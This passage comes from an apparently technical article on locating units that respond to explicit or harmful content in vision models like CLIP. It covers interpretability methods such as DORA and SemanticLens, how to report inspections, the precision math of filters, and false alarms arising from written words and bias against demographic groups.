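In the invented example, a search that finds no unit lowers the probability that the data contained explicit images only from 50% to 30%. A failed search is even weaker evidence that the model cannot recognise such images, because the information may be spread over many units, as CLIP's knowledge of San Francisco presumably was. The inspector may also miss a unit that exists because the images used in the search don't include what it responds to. Bykov and colleagues describe such a case in unit 744 in the last convolutional layer of CLIP RN50, a smaller model than the one that contains unit 1543. The unit's synthesised image shows that it responds to *Star Wars*, but its top ImageNet pictures don't reveal this because ImageNet has no pictures from the films. An inspector who used a collection without explicit images could misname a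 harmful-content unit in the same way.

DORA tries to avoid this problem by using neither labels nor a collection of images. It synthesises several images for each unit in a layer and records how strongly they activate every unit in that layer. If rᵢ is the list of average activations for unit i's images, the distance between units i and j is

d(i, j) = √[ (1 − cos(rᵢ, rⱼ)) / 2 ].

Two units that respond to similar things tend to activate for each other's images, so the distance between them is small. An outlier-detection method then picks out units unusually far from their neighbours, and a person looks at their synthesised images. Units for something unrelated to the model's task should often be among these outliers.

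Bykov and colleagues applied this to ResNet18, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and flagged about 1% of the 512 units in one layer. The synthesised images for one of them, unit 154, resembled Chinese characters. To test the unit, they copied 998 ImageNet photographs and added seven random Chinese characters to each copy at a random position. The unit's AUROC for telling the copies from the originals was 0.94, the highest in the layer. The two sets differed only in the added characters, so subject or background cannot explain the result. The same design would suit hate symbols, which researchers could also paste onto ordinary photographs.

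The number of units flagged affects what an inspector finds. In another network, Bykov and colleagues found the unit for Latin lettering only after raising the share of flagged units from 1% to 3.5%.

Their results for CLIP RN50 are more relevant to harmful content. The method flagged six of the layer's 2,048 units as outliers. The strongest responded to white backgrounds, and the others seemed to detect rare but ordinary concepts. The layer also contained a cluster of units for explicit or pornographic content. The researchers found it on a two-dimensional map of the distances, and an inspector who read only the list of outliers would have missed it.

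This failure follows from the method's design, because units that sit among similar units don't stand out. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that DORA may miss unwanted behaviour that is widespread in a layer. In a model trained on web data, explicit content may be one of the normal subjects. The cluster is also some evidence that explicit units form in more than one CLIP model, although this evidence comes from looking at pictures.

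### Searching by text

A newer tool lets an inspector type in a concept and find the units closest to it. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, first collect the images in a dataset that activate each unit most. They crop each image to the part that contributed to the activation, turn the crops into vectors with a model such as CLIP, and average the vectors. About 30 images per unit were enough for a stable average in their ImageNet experiments. If vₖ is the average for unit k, t is the vector for the search text and t₀ is the vector for an empty text template, the search returns the unit with the highest value of

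cos(t, vₖ) − cos(t₀, vₖ).

Once the averages exist, each new search takes almost no computation, so an inspector could try hundreds of phrases for different kinds of sexual, violent and hateful content. The inspector can also compare every unit with lists of concepts that the model should and shouldn't use. Units that match neither list are worth examining more closely. Dreyer and colleagues see this as an advantage over linear probes, which test only for concepts that someone thought of in advance.

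But the search depends on the images in the dataset. If none are explicit, the average for an explicit unit will reflect whatever else activates it, as happened with the *Star Wars* unit on ImageNet pictures. Averaging can also hide a second subject. Suppose 27 of a unit's 30 images show one subject and three show nudity, and the vectors for the two subjects are perpendicular. The cosine between the average and "nudity" would be only 0.11, so the unit would probably rank low in the search.

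A search for "nudity" can also return a false match, because some unit always has the highest score even if nothing in the layer responds to nudity. An inspector therefore needs to compare that score with the best scores for phrases the model is unlikely to represent, and then test the unit on labelled images.

### What an inspection report should state

When a search finds no NSFW neuron, a useful report describes the search in enough detail for someone else to repeat it and see what it could have missed. Without that detail, readers can't tell whether the search was thorough or just a brief look at some images.

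| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Scope | The model version, the layers and number of units searched, and the method |
| Probing set | The sources, the definition of each category, who labelled the images, and the number of harmful images and hard negatives |
| Threshold | How the activations were pooled, the threshold, and whether the team fixed it before the final test |
| Error rates | Recall and false-alarm rate on new images, with margins of error, for each category and for the hard negatives |
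| Controls | Scores for random directions and a linear probe, and the effect of switching off comparable units if the report makes a causal claim |
| Repetitions | Results for resampled images, other image sources and, where possible, other training runs |

A negative result also needs a positive control, a concept the inspector knows the model represents. If the search can't find a unit for a harmless concept about as rare as nudity, its failure to find one for nudity is weak evidence that none exists. If a linear probe detects explicit images well but no single unit does, the report should include that too.

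Measuring the false-alarm rate precisely takes many more harmless images than most tests include. A detector that raised no false alarms on the 83 harmless images in Xu and colleagues' test could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.5%, at 95% confidence. Estimating a rate of 1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 10,000 harmless images.

### The cost of a filter

If b is the base rate of harmful images, R the filter's recall and F its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless images flagged), then

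precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F).

If 1% of a million images are harmful, a filter with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate catches 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful images. It also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 harmless ones, so only about 15% of the flagged images are harmful.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged images. Reviewing each one for ten seconds would take about 160 hours per million images scanned. A website that removes them automatically would wrongly remove 49,500 of every million images scanned. A company cleaning a training set might accept losing 5% of its harmless images, but about 0.1% of the remaining images would still be harmful, which is roughly a million in a collection of a billion. Birhane and colleagues use the same rate to ask how many images of sexual abuse anyone would accept in a dataset of that size.

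These error rates are not pessimistic for a single unit or SAE feature. If the scores of harmful and harmless images follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.98 corresponds to a recall of about 90% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Xu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.98 for their nudity feature, so even that feature would give a filter much like this one, if it worked as well on web photographs as on generated pictures. Raising the threshold until half the flagged images were harmful would reduce recall to about 67%.

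Running a second detector on only the flagged images would raise precision to 77% and lower recall to 81%, if it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent. Two detectors that both use CLIP would probably share many mistakes, so precision would rise less.

### Units and trained detectors

A team usually has little reason to filter with one unit when a probe is available. It needs labelled images to set the unit's threshold and measure its errors, and it can use the same images to train a probe on the whole layer. In the comparison on medical images, probes also usually beat the best unit. A single unit has an advantage mainly when labelled images are so scarce that a probe would overfit.

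Internal activations are still useful for filtering, and two detectors for image generators combine many of them. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, trained a small network on the noise that Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicts while it generates a picture. The detector decides at step 5 of 50, so it can block a picture before most of the computation is done. They trained it on 1,400 prompts from I2P (the benchmark of harmful prompts) and 1,400 harmless captions from COCO, then tested it on 647 new prompts of each kind. It classified 91.0% of these unaltered prompts correctly, and 93.9% of prompts that attackers had altered to evade filters.

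*AEIOU* scores a prompt before image generation starts. For each attention head in the text encoder, it computes a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts, and the score is the prompt's average position along these directions. A search for a single "NSFW" component would miss differences between the heads. One separated violent and hateful prompts, but not sexual ones, from harmless prompts, while another did well on sexual and hateful prompts but not on violent ones. Scoring reuses activations that the generator needs anyway and took 0.64 milliseconds per prompt.

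The table shows what the results imply at a base rate of 1%. It includes OpenAI's moderation tool, which both studies tested. The figures for the SAE feature are the estimates from its AUROC.

| Detector | Test material | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision at a base rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity SAE feature | 118 generated images | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| In-generation detector | 1,294 plain prompts | 95% | 26.1% | 3.5% |
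| OpenAI's moderation tool | The same 1,294 prompts | 95% | 44.5% | 2.1% |
| Attention-head directions | More than 33,000 prompts | 98.3% | 0.85% | 54% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | The same 33,000 prompts | 29.8% | 0.10% | 75% |

These rows don't rank the detectors, because the detectors handle different material and use different thresholds. OpenAI's tool had a similar AUROC in both studies (0.89 and 0.86), although its two rows seem to show completely different strengths. Yang and colleagues report the false-alarm rate at a recall of 95%, which is a demanding setting. The in-generation detector would have a precision of about 9% at the threshold that gave the 91.0% accuracy if its errors were evenly divided between harmful and harmless prompts.

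The tests of both prompt detectors may also have been too easy. They use COCO captions as the harmless prompts, and *AEIOU* also removed captions containing sensitive words. COCO captions are plain descriptions of photographs, while users of image generators wrote I2P's prompts, so a detector could partly separate the two by writing style. This is a serious possibility because only about a quarter of the pictures that Poppi and colleagues generated from I2P's sexual prompts set off their image detectors, so a detector that recognises about 90% of I2P's prompts is probably responding to many that would produce harmless pictures. Harmless prompts from the same kind of users would be a better test.

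None of this directly compares a unit with a trained image classifier. One widely used classifier is Stable Diffusion's Safety Checker, which Yang and colleagues describe as applying CLIP-based classifiers to the finished picture. A fair comparison would run the best unit, a probe and the Safety Checker on the same images and report their recall at the same false-alarm rate.

### Written words and groups of people

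One predictable kind of false alarm for CLIP units comes from written words. CLIP's Spider-Man unit also fires for a picture of the word "spider", so a unit for sexual content may well fire for a sex-education poster, a book cover or a screenshot of a news headline about sexual assault. If 1% of images are harmful, 2% of the harmless ones contain such words, and the unit fires for half of those, this alone adds 9,900 false alarms per million images.

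The paired test from DORA would measure the effect well. Researchers could take ordinary photographs, add a sexual word to one copy and random letters to another, and count how many of each exceed the threshold. Comparing the counts would show whether the unit responds to the meaning of the word or to lettering in general. Words may also help harmful images get past a filter. Birhane and colleagues cite earlier work showing that misleading text can fool CLIP, so adding a harmless word to an explicit picture might lower the score it gets from a filter that uses the whole model.

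The second kind of error comes from associations between groups of people and sexual content. When Birhane and colleagues searched LAION-400M for words such as "Asian", "Indian", "Nigerian" and "Latina", they got many pictures from pornographic websites. A model trained on similar data may learn to link the appearance of women from these groups with sexual captions. A unit for sexual content could then fire more readily for ordinary photographs of these women.

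CLIP makes related errors. Birhane and colleagues report that, in a test described in the CLIP paper, the model assigned about 14% of images of people labelled Black to categories such as "gorilla", "thief" or "criminal". The test made the whole model choose from a list of categories, so it shows that CLIP has harmful associations but doesn't measure how any single unit behaves.

In the audit, the share of pairs that LAION's CLIP tags marked as NSFW also varied by search word. Among pairs with a sexual term in the caption or web address, it was 1.4% for "Desi" (a word for people of South Asian origin), 8.6% for "Latina" and 9.9% for "Nun". Nobody checked which images were explicit, and the share of harmless captions may differ between search words, so these figures are not error rates.

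An overall error rate can hide a large difference between groups. In the filter example, suppose one group appears in 10% of the harmless images and has a false-alarm rate of 14%, while the rate for all other images is 4%. The overall rate is still 5%, but this group accounts for 28% of the false alarms. If a company used the filter to clean a training set, it would lose 14% of the harmless images showing that group. Birhane and colleagues warn that filtering without regard to context can erase marginalised people's experiences in this way.

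To measure such differences, researchers need harmless photographs of people from each group in similar clothes, poses and settings. With 300 photographs per group, the difference between false-alarm rates of 4% and 14% would have a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, small enough to detect the difference reliably. Researchers have to measure the rates at the threshold the filter will use, because two groups can have the same rate at one threshold and very different rates at another.
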